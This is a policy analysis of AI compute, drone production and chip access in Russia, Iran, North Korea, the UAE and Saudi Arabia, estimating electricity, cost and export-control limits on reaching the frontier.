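Russian developers also build on foreign open-weight models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and the American Llama, even though Putin has demanded that defence and government use only domestic AI. A Russian system built on Qwen can run entirely on Russian computers, so foreign governments can't switch it off, but its abilities still depend on what Alibaba chooses to publish.

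#### People, money and power

The war has driven many technical specialists out of Russia. Nebius, an AI cloud company that grew out of Yandex's former parent, now operates abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such companies prefer countries where institutions restrain governments and elites. Authoritarian rule therefore directly weakens Russia's AI industry. Russia plans to train 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, five times as many as in 2022. But new graduates can't quickly replace people who have built large systems, and the best of them may leave too.

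Russia is also short of money for AI. The strategy's target is for companies to invest about $11 billion a year in AI by 2030, 8% of what Rhodium expects Chinese firms to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The war competes for the same funds, and high interest rates have made borrowing expensive. It is uncertain how much AI investment Russia has lost as a result. In the Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026), the economist Kirill Chernovol calls Russia a "secondary AI power", level with Singapore and Japan in its number of cloud clusters with AI chips. That count doesn't measure the clusters' size.

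Electricity is the one input Russia has in abundance. A site like Colossus 2 would use about 11 TWh a year, roughly 1% of what Russia generates. But the site would be a large, fragile target. Alabuga is more than 1,000 km from Ukraine and still needs metal netting over its roofs and air-defence guns around it.

### Iran after the 2026 war

Much less is known about Iran, and the 2026 war with the United States and Israel has made older information unreliable. The best clues about its drone industry come from its trade with Russia, which has partly reversed. Iran supplied Russia with its first Shaheds and the parts for its first Gerans. In 2026 Iran reportedly attacked the United Arab Emirates with Geran-2s from the Izhevsk plant, and Kyiv Post says Russia is re-exporting drones to Iran. Parts also travel across the Caspian Sea, and Israel bombed the Iranian port of Bandar Anzali to interrupt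 that route, according to Slovenske novice.

This could mean that bombing had badly cut Iran's own production, that Iran wanted the Russian versions because they resist jamming better, or both. Public evidence doesn't support a good estimate of how many drones Iran can make now. Iran could evidently still use them during the war, since a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March. The design is also simple enough that production could continue after the loss of a factory. The United States and China have both copied the design, and the American copy first saw combat in the campaign against Iran.

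Iran has very little chance of reaching the AI frontier, although there is no reliable count of its chips. By Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China share less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Iran has been under strict sanctions for longer than Russia. Iran has good engineering universities, but many of their graduates emigrate, and the country had serious power cuts even before the war. It signed an agreement on AI with Russia in 2025, but Russia has few chips to spare and isn't trying to reach the frontier itself, despite having a much larger economy and plenty of electricity. Like Russia, Iran can adapt open-weight models and put small vision programs on drones.

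### What cheap drones can and cannot do

Cheap drones can do a lot of damage. Ukrainian strikes in November 2026 affected about 60% of Russia's oil-refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), though "affected" can mean anything from a brief stoppage to heavy damage. Ukraine overtook Russia in long-range drone launches in March 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. So a country can mass-produce such weapons without authoritarian rule or a frontier AI company.

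Mass-produced drones are effective even when most of them do not get through. Ukraine stopped about 82% of the drones that Russia launched in November. If all of them had been Geran-2s, Russia would have spent about $200,000 to $450,000 for each drone that got through. The real figure is lower because some were cheaper decoys. A Patriot interceptor costs around $5.5 million, so Ukraine uses cheaper defences where it can, including guns, jamming and interceptor drones.

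Those defences have improved quickly. In the last full week of November they stopped 91% of propeller drones and decoys but only 77% of jet-powered drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Jet-powered drones were about two and a half times as likely to get through, which explains why Russia rebuilt its production lines around them. People in Russia's workshops and at the front can change a design within weeks, and one Geran reached Ukraine no more than seven days after leaving the factory.

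Drones that explode on arrival can burn a refinery or make a road too dangerous to use, but Russia still needs infantry to occupy towns, guard prisoners and run checkpoints. It also needs more drone crews. In April 2026 Alabuga's technical college was offering young men 150,000 rubles a month to operate Gerans and promising that they would stay away from the front.

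## North Korea: a poor state with nuclear weapons, skilled hackers and little electricity

North Korea is much poorer than Russia or Iran and publishes hardly any statistics, so most figures for its economy come from South Korea. The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, bases its estimates on intelligence and trade data, according to CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026). Herald Business' *North Korea's economy grows at 3%-plus rate for 3rd straight year* (2026) reports that the bank put the North's 2025 GDP at $26.6 billion in constant prices. National income in current prices was $33.8 billion, which includes foreign currency earned by sending troops to Russia. UNdata, a United Nations database, gives a GDP of $15.2 billion, apparently for 2022. On any of these figures, the economy is too small for frontier AI.

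### One data centre against the whole economy

North Korea generated an estimated 25.3 TWh of electricity in 2024, 4.2% of South Korea's output, according to South Korean statistics agency figures in The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage* (2026). That is an average of 2.9 GW for the whole country, about half of what some analysts expected OpenAI alone to have by the end of 2026. A data centre with 1 GW of computing hardware, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in mid-2026, would use more than a third of North Korea's electricity, or 8.76 TWh a year, before cooling.

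One gigawatt could power about 465,000 processors at Colossus 2's power per chip. They would cost about $19 billion at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI uses a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt for the cost of a complete site.

| | Needed for 1 GW | Compared with North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8.76 TWh a year | 35% of generation in 2024 |
| AI chips | about $19 billion | 70% of GDP in 2025 |
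| Complete site | about $38 billion | 143% of GDP, or 80 years of recorded goods exports |

Foreign estimates of North Korea's power supply can vary widely, according to *North Korea’s Energy Sector* (2023) by 38 North, an American research group that studies the country. 주 (2026), a journalist who once lived in Pyongyang, argues in *무기는 만드는데 ‘발전’은 못 해…北 신기한 핵능력* that South Korean statistics on the North are often too high but that the figure for its power supply is roughly right. A senior railway official told 주 in 1997 that national output was 1.6 GW, and defectors say the supply is about twice as good now. The grid reportedly loses between 20% and more than 50% of its electricity before it reaches users, so a 1 GW site that depended on the grid would take at least 43% of what is left.

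North Korea's electricity supply is growing slowly. The country has built no new coal-fired stations in the past decade and has mostly added small hydroelectric ones, according to 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026). A new solar station in the city of Haeju can produce up to 10 MW. If its panels average 15% of that over a year, it would take more than 600 such stations to supply an average of 1 GW. Large turbines are hard to get. North Korea reportedly smuggled in two second-hand 200 MW turbines in 2017, and one broke down within a year. Satellites recorded more light at night in June 2026 than three years earlier, but the Mongolian towns 38 North used for comparison were still about 30% brighter.

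North Korea generates too little electricity to support a company like OpenAI, but enough to run a data centre that could train a good model. A 100 MW site would need about 3.5% of national generation, and the grid already gives the military and industry priority over households. With the same chips as Colossus 2, the site would have the equivalent of about 117,000 H100s, more than Huawei's campus at Horinger. Khang Vu therefore overstates the limit in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), a column from The Diplomat copied by QOSHE, which argues that the country doesn't generate enough electricity for AI data centres.

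### AI research with little hardware

North Korea has talented programmers. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* (2024) reports that students from the country's two leading technical universities took the top four places in an American company's hacking competition in 2023. A programmer who studied at one of these universities before defecting said North Koreans could develop generative AI but would struggle to get fast hardware, internet access and contact with foreign researchers. This is one person's opinion, though it fits the other evidence.

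North Korea publishes little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, which put the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000, more than 5,000 times as many. Roughly 70 of the North Korean papers had Chinese co-authors, despite a UN ban on scientific cooperation. The count is a poor measure of ability because it leaves out North Korea's own journals and includes some papers that merely use common statistical methods, but no plausible correction would close the gap with China.

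North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many of its universities have added AI courses since 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The survey also describes a 2022 paper on training a program to fight simulated battles, with rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for surviving longer. The paper is good evidence that the military is interested in AI, but not that the army has a useful system.

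In October 2026 a Pyongyang exhibition showed the country's first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A banner presented it as a domestic model. According to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* (2026), its developers probably adapted a foreign open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (2026) leaves its origin open. State television showed the chatbot answering questions, so it probably exists, but nobody outside the country has tested it. An on-screen warning tells users not to ask about politics, which suggests that the underlying model could answer political questions.

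#### Chips and rented computing

Information about hardware is much weaker. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026) reports that state agencies were ordering top graphics processors, at tens of thousands of dollars each, through trading companies in China. The account comes from one unnamed source in China who gave no quantities, so it could describe a dozen processors or several thousand. The trade is plausible, since China's own smugglers handle hundreds of thousands of such chips. In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim (2026), a political scientist in Seoul, mentions older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors, which would suit image analysis and drones, but also describes these only as reported.

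There is no public evidence that North Korea rents AI chips abroad. 38 North's 2024 survey raised cloud computing as a risk, because North Korean researchers could use foreign chips without importing any. The American rule of November 2026 covers North Korean companies, but customers who hide their identity may evade it.

#### Foreign models in the hands of hackers

North Koreans use foreign AI. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs abroad under false names, were using commercial AI services to write code and hide their identities. South Korea's intelligence service had earlier reported that North Korean hackers used generative AI to look for targets. The company and the agency see different parts of this activity, so their agreement makes the reports somewhat more credible.

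38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a North Korean worker who used a language model to answer questions during a job interview and heard the same day from about 20 other companies offering AI work. This account rests on one investigator's unpublished observations. If the case is typical, the jobs could be worth more to North Korea than the wages, because some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' technology. The paper also mentions reports of a new AI unit in military intelligence, Research Center 227, that may use such skills. Its size and equipment are unknown.

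### What stolen cryptocurrency could buy

Hacking also brings in money on a scale that few poor countries can match. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has published yearly estimates of what North Korean hackers steal:

| Year | Estimated theft | Share of Colossus 2's $35.8 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | 4% |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | 6% |

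North Korea's thefts in 2025 were worth more than four times its recorded goods exports. Even so, paying for Colossus 2 would take almost 18 years of theft at that rate. The income is also irregular, since about $1.5 billion of the 2025 total came from a single exchange, Bybit.

The thieves also can't spend all of the money, because they have to pay middlemen and governments recover some of it. *북, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (이, 2026) reports that investigators have linked North Korean groups to a recent theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The newspaper that published Kim's column reports that the United States is trying to seize $1.2 billion connected with the theft.

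Suppose, generously, that the government spent the whole 2025 total on AI chips. At $40,000 each, it could buy about 50,000 B300s, equivalent to roughly 125,000 H100s. With their servers, they would need a little over 100 MW. That is 7% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but such a cluster could complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in only a few days.

Neither money nor electricity would stop North Korea from training a model a year or two behind the frontier, if it gave up everything else it buys with stolen money. Getting the chips would be harder, because it would need nearly a fifth as much compute as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It would also need engineers who had run a cluster of that size. Nothing public suggests that it has tried.

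### Drones, Russian help and the lessons of Kursk

North Korea has made more visible progress with drones. *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones* (Nover, 2025) reports that in March 2025 state media showed the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, supervising a test of attack drones with AI. In October 2026 the government demonstrated small AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles, according to the columnist Kim. These claims come from state media, and film of a drone hitting a target can't show whether software found the target or a person steered the drone. The claims are technically plausible, however, because Russia's V2U drone seems to find targets on its own with very modest equipment.

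A North Korean party congress in February 2026 announced that every branch of the armed forces would adopt AI, including the one that controls nuclear missiles. Vu doubts that North Korea has suitable training data. Russia could share recordings from Ukraine, but that war has been fought mainly on land and with great depth behind the front, while Seoul is only 50 km from the border. The navy and air force would have to rely on simulations. Vu worries most about a nuclear system that mistakes a lost connection for an attack on the leadership. This could happen without frontier AI if the government trusted a poor system.

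Russia is helping North Korea produce attack drones. *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine* (Swanström, Szepanski and Huard, 2026) argues that North Korean workers and engineers at Russia's Alabuga drone factory have learnt how to mass-produce them at home, at sites such as the Bangyon Aircraft Factory. Nobody outside North Korea has a reliable figure for output there. Building 10,000 a year would cost a manageable 1% to 3% of North Korea's GDP if each drone cost the same as a Geran-2 costs Russia ($35,000 to $80,000), though North Korea would probably have to import engines and electronics.

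North Korea has already supplied Russia's war on an industrial scale. Ships carried nearly 16,000 containers to Russia in 20 months, enough to hold 4.2 to 5.8 million artillery shells. This is weaker evidence of factory capacity than it looks, because some of the shells were so old that Russia had to rework them.

North Korean soldiers have also fought under constant drone surveillance. About 12,000 went to Russia, mainly for the fighting in the Kursk region, and Ukraine's military intelligence counts more than 7,000 killed or wounded. A memorial that Kim Jong Un opened in April 2026 lists over 2,200 names, which also indicates losses in the thousands. Survivors can teach others how to hide from drones, work through jamming and use small drones alongside infantry. But they are about 1% of an army of more than a million, and Swanström and colleagues think that few units have learned these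 lessons so far.

None of this amounts to a robot army. North Korea has no known humanoid industry, and even at the mass-production price of $20,000 each, the bodies alone for a million humanoids would cost $20 billion, three-quarters of the country's GDP. It could afford a force of attack drones, but these would be munitions aimed by people, as Russia's are.

### It built the bomb, so why not superintelligence?

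North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, a decade after a famine, and has kept building more under heavy sanctions. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un claimed that the country's capacity to make nuclear material had more than doubled in five years. Poverty and sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, so anyone who argues that they rule out superintelligence has to explain why it would be different.

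Although North Korea has nuclear weapons, it has never managed to build a large nuclear power station. In 2010 state media promised that a home-made light-water reactor would soon be running. 주 blames the long failure on control systems and special alloys that North Korea cannot make, and on the Soviet Union and China, which held back reactor technology because they knew what it was for. 38 North reports, however, that an experimental reactor now appears to be starting up. The government could make a small amount of nuclear material at any price, but it has struggled for decades to run large, complicated machinery reliably, and a frontier AI programme depends more on the second ability.

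The two projects also differ in how much rivals' progress matters. A bomb of 1940s design still destroys a city, however good American weapons become. Superintelligence might be a fixed target too, and one that gets easier to reach as algorithms improve. Suppose North Korea had 7,000 H100e, a thousandth of the forecast for OpenAI at the end of 2026, and the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. It could match OpenAI's best model of that date after log 1,000 ÷ log 3 = 6.3 years. If superintelligence required a further thousandfold increase in effective compute, North Korea would need 12.6 years in total, assuming that it learnt every new method immediately, and its rivals would have advanced further by then.

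A nuclear bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. North Korea also has its own uranium, and it can add to its stockpile for decades because the material lasts. A frontier AI laboratory, by contrast, needs hundreds of thousands of chips, which North Korea can't make. Smuggling them in slowly doesn't work well, because the first ones would be obsolete before the last arrived.

It is harder to compare how easily North Korea could hide a nuclear programme and an AI programme. Satellites can watch reactors and seismometers can detect underground tests, but enrichment plants are fairly easy to hide. A gigawatt data centre would be conspicuous in a country that averages 2.9 GW of electricity, because of its cooling equipment and the blackouts in towns that lost power to supply it. A 10 MW site could fit inside an ordinary factory. Even if outsiders saw the building, they might not know what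 the model could do, since training produces no seismic signal as an underground nuclear test does.

Arriving late would be North Korea's biggest disadvantage in superintelligence. The country got the bomb about 60 years after the United States, yet its weapons still deter an invasion because a few surviving missiles could do unbearable damage. A North Korean superintelligence that arrived years after America's, however, would face systems with better software and thousands of times as many chips. It might still strengthen surveillance and hacking, but it would be unlikely to give North Korea parity with any other country.

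The analogy with building the bomb does hold for the politics. Kim Jong Un can put a weapons programme ahead of his population's needs. KEI's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* cites a World Food Programme estimate that 40% of the population is undernourished. The programme can draw on foreign help and smuggled parts, and the nuclear arsenal would make it risky for another country to bomb a North Korean data centre. The analogy also holds for limited technical aims, such as a drone that recognises vehicles or a model that helps hackers, where a few chips are enough and last year's software still works. If a finished superintelligence could run on a few thousand chips and North Korea got hold of a copy, the task would look much more like building the bomb.

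## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: money and energy, with chips by American permission

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have capital, electricity and legal access to American chips, all of which North Korea lacks. Ruling families govern both countries, and neither has a chip industry, so they show how much compute an autocracy can get when the US government allows it to buy American chips.

The state investment funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). But the Gulf states produce only about 2% of world GDP, and they invest tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, out of close to $1 trillion worldwide.

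Sources disagree about whether energy in the two countries is cheap. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* lists low-cost power among the region's attractions, but a GovAI researcher cited by Epoch AI found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. As in China, price matters less than supply. At full size, the UAE's planned AI campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

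### Announced and working capacity

President Trump and the UAE's president attended the launch of that campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, which is supposed to reach 5 GW. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW site for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects 200 MW and 253,000 H100e by December 2026, then the full gigawatt and about 2 million H100e by January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion. These projections rely on a satellite picture taken in November 2025, before the war with Iran. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as having no working compute. OpenAI's Texas site already has 1.02 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

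Saudi Arabia's AI company is Humain, founded in May 2025 and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It aims for 1.7 GW of data centres in 2027 and 3 GW by 2030, but its chip orders are much smaller. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an October agreement for about 27,000 Nvidia processors. Humain also has AMD processors in service and plans up to 250 MW more from 2027, according to AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) covers a third project, a campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea.

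| Project | Target | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW by early 2028 | First 200 MW due in December |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4 GW | Plan under revision |
| Humain's new Nvidia systems | 84 MW by August 2027 | First 14 MW due by the end of the year |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | 1 GW by 2030 | Running, size not published |
| Oxagon | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction |

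Humain's first 14 MW will hold about 6,000 B300s, or 15,000 H100e. If that capacity and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE open on time, together they will provide about 270,000 H100e, or 0.5% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by then. This total leaves out Humain's AMD systems and smaller Emirati projects, such as one reported in CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

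Humain also has much less money than its targets require. At Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion. The oil company Aramco acquired 49% of Humain in November, leaving the state's Public Investment Fund with 51%. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in contributions linked to that deal, in addition to $667 million of state financing. Humain is seeking another $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund. Together these sums would pay for about 5% of the 3 GW, so most of the cost will have to come from customers and outside investors. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for 50 MW at Oxagon.

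### The chips and the conditions

In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, under strict security and reporting conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is roughly 88,000 H100e per company. Both had wanted far more, with G42 seeking 100,000 chips a year and Humain advertising 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

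The chips were slow to arrive. Humain received some in December 2025. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the arrival of his country's first batch in May 2026, a year after the campus was launched. In return for access to the chips, the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's American data centres.

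In July 2026 Washington gave the UAE much better terms. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two Emirati AI companies, which must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.
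- Certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries in the UAE.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, though officials intend to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says the rule does not generally ease chip exports, while according to Just Security it gives the government and G42 almost unrestricted access. Both can be right because the few exempt buyers include those most likely to build something large. The rule does not define what it means to become an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

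Saudi Arabia still depends on individual American approvals for chips. Both countries are autocracies that can pay, so the difference between them comes from their relations with Washington. Before July, American permission also limited the UAE more than money did. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE needs about 100,000 B300 chips, nearly three times as many as G42's licence allowed.

### Control over the building, the chips and the models

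The host government has the most power over a data centre because it controls the land, the police and the electricity supply. The UAE's head of cyber security said in November that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Both Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", where foreign data would stay under foreign law, but this protection would depend on the host's willingness to honour it.

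Control over the chips is divided. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. American rules limit who may use the chips, and the US government decides whether G42 can buy more. An unnamed American customer will use 50 MW of Humain's planned Nvidia systems.

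OpenAI controls its models as long as nobody else obtains their parameters, or weights. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, recommends binding weights to secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that outside software can't read. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the developer's server would send the key only after checking that the chip was genuine and running approved software. If the developer stopped sending keys, the model could not be restarted. However, people who physically hold a chip have more ways to attack it than remote hackers do. It is not publicly known how far OpenAI will use such protection in Abu Dhabi.

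### If a host government seized a site

There is no public sign that either government is considering this. If the UAE took over Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, it would have enough compute to do the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about two days. At full size, the site would have more compute than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025, but less than a third of what OpenAI is forecast to have at the end of 2026.

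The new owner would soon run into four shortages:

- **New chips.** Washington would stop deliveries, and at recent growth rates the site's share of the world's compute would fall by 84% in two years.
- **Software support.** The installed software would keep working, but Nvidia would no longer fix faults or adapt it to new kinds of model.
- **Engineers.** Only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's, by an estimate in Just Security. Many of the foreigners would probably leave.
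- **Model weights.** If OpenAI's protection held, the UAE would have to use open-weight models or train its own.

The financial cost would be much larger than the site's value. Washington could freeze the more than $1 trillion that the UAE has invested in the United States, and the completed site would be worth less than 4% of that. The site is also close to an air base that houses American troops.

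A government could put pressure on a tenant without seizing anything. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's client note *AI Data Center Buildout* warns that a state can change taxes, energy rules or data laws once investors have paid for a data centre they can't move. Secretly copying the weights would be more dangerous than seizure or pressure, because the UAE could keep its chip supply as long as nobody found out, and it would have the hardware to run many copies of any model it stole.

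### Local models and drones

Neither country has an AI developer near the frontier. A university in Abu Dhabi worked with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras on K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is developing an Arabic model with the Californian start-up Luma AI, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Humain has also agreed to work with France's Mistral. Saudi officials were already emphasising applications over new models before the war. Neither country is a significant producer of humanoid robots or their parts, so either would have to import a robot army. Drones are a more realistic prospect. The July rule lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes, including those for aircraft that can fly 300 km or more.

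### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the region. Amazon's services there were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target.

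Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six people who said the UAE was revising its plan for a single 5 GW campus. It reports that the first phase will continue with extra protection, but the rest will probably be spread across the country, with some of it underground or inside mountains. Smaller sites are harder to destroy all at once, but each needs its own power, cooling and air defence, and they would be less convenient for training one very large model. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

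Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a cost model described in Just Security. To account for the war, the model adds a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. On these assumptions, which Just Security calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE probably earns a lower return than one in the United States. For Stargate UAE, the premium would be about $190 million a year. The model assumes that insurers will cover the site at all, and CSIS treats the price of war insurance on that scale as an open question.

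The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, also threatened the Gulf states' oil money. About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through the strait. In April the UAE and Saudi Arabia could still export just over 5 million a day by pipeline. Epoch AI rated the risk to Gulf investment in AI as high and the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high. It did not expect a long closure to derail the AI industry, because large American companies pay for most of the construction.

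Later news fits that forecast fairly well. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* found that investment decisions were pausing about three months into the war, with the strait still closed and oil at around $100 a barrel. In October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference to 2027. But in November OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, and regional funds were reportedly discussing a part in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Soliman (2026) had argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, that it was a mistake to declare those plans dead. The projects have survived so far, but the Gulf is no longer an obviously good place for a company's most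 important computers.

### American influence, or American chips at risk

Supporters of the chip sales see them as a way to tie the Gulf to the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that they will deepen the region's reliance on American hardware and software if Washington enforces tight security. Chips become obsolete quickly, which supports this view. A host that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them, so the United States regains leverage with each new generation.

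Critics reply that Washington has given much of that leverage away. Just Security argues that the July rule required no visible new concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia, and that it left American officials less able to inspect sites and protect model weights. It also notes that the first approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing makes it harder to judge whether security came first, though it does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision.

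The most specific warning was that Chinese companies could rent chips from exempt buyers in the UAE. The conditions that prevented this were part of export licences, which exempt buyers no longer need. The November 2026 rule on remote access closes much of this gap on paper, but enforcing it depends on what G42 and other operators are willing to report about their customers.

The Gulf states also have influence over American developers, because the developers want Gulf money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, though he had reservations about enriching dictators. A government's shareholding may make a company reluctant to offend that government, though it does not give the government the model's weights.

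The UAE's investments look like a hedge between American technology and alternatives, although its ambassador said in May that the country was "not hedging". MGX has put money into Mistral, and the UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France. These investments give Abu Dhabi another source of models, as well as sites far from Iranian missiles, but not another source of advanced chips, because French data centres depend on the same American designs.

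## Whether borrowed AI or self-building factories could remove the limits

The Gulf monarchies get their chips with American permission, which Russia, Iran and North Korea have no prospect of receiving. Those three could still try to get around the shortage by downloading a published model, stealing a secret one, asking China for help, or waiting until AI can run factories that build more factories. If any of these worked well enough, the argument that they cannot build superintelligence or a robot army would fail.

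### Running a published model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much hardware a borrowed model needs. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes (TB) at 4 bits each. Some parts need more bits, so the actual files are larger. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) puts those for K3.1 Pro, its equally large successor, at about 1.56 TB. The chips also need working memory for the text each user has sent.

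| Chips | Total memory | Room for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300s or 8 AMD MI355Xs | 2.3 TB | Yes, in a single server |
| 16 Nvidia B200s | about 3 TB | Yes, though eight are too few |
| 12–16 Nvidia H200s | 1.7–2.3 TB | Yes |
| 16 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | 2.3 TB | Yes, judging by memory alone |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a free program for running language models, describes the eight B300s as only just big enough. At $40,000 each they cost $320,000. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, puts a complete H200 system at 100 to 200 million yen, or around $1 million. Huawei says its Ascend chips ran K3.1 Pro from the day Moonshot published it, so a state might not need Nvidia's at all.

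One server can hold the model but run it well for only a few people. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for regular use, according to Northflank, which sells such hosting. Suppose, roughly, that each B300 produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, which takes about 4% of its rated arithmetic capacity. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads, 64 chips could run about 1,300 copies at once. A thousand chips could run 20,000 copies. They would use a little over 2 MW and cost $40 million, a fiftieth of the money North Korea stole in 2025.

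Twenty thousand copies working day and night could do a lot for a country with few skilled people, such as writing software, translating documents and checking engineering designs. They would also make many mistakes. CafeF reports that in GDPx, a SemiAnalysis test of work in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity, the open model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 5.4% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 2.7%. The best closed model completed 12%. K3.1 Pro is much larger than either open model and may do better.

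Russian companies already rely on borrowed models, and their use is growing fast but is still small. Customers of one Russian cloud provider, MTS Web Services, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). On the assumption above, 26 B300s could have produced all those tokens. A single DeepSeek model handled 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November on the OpenRouter marketplace, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

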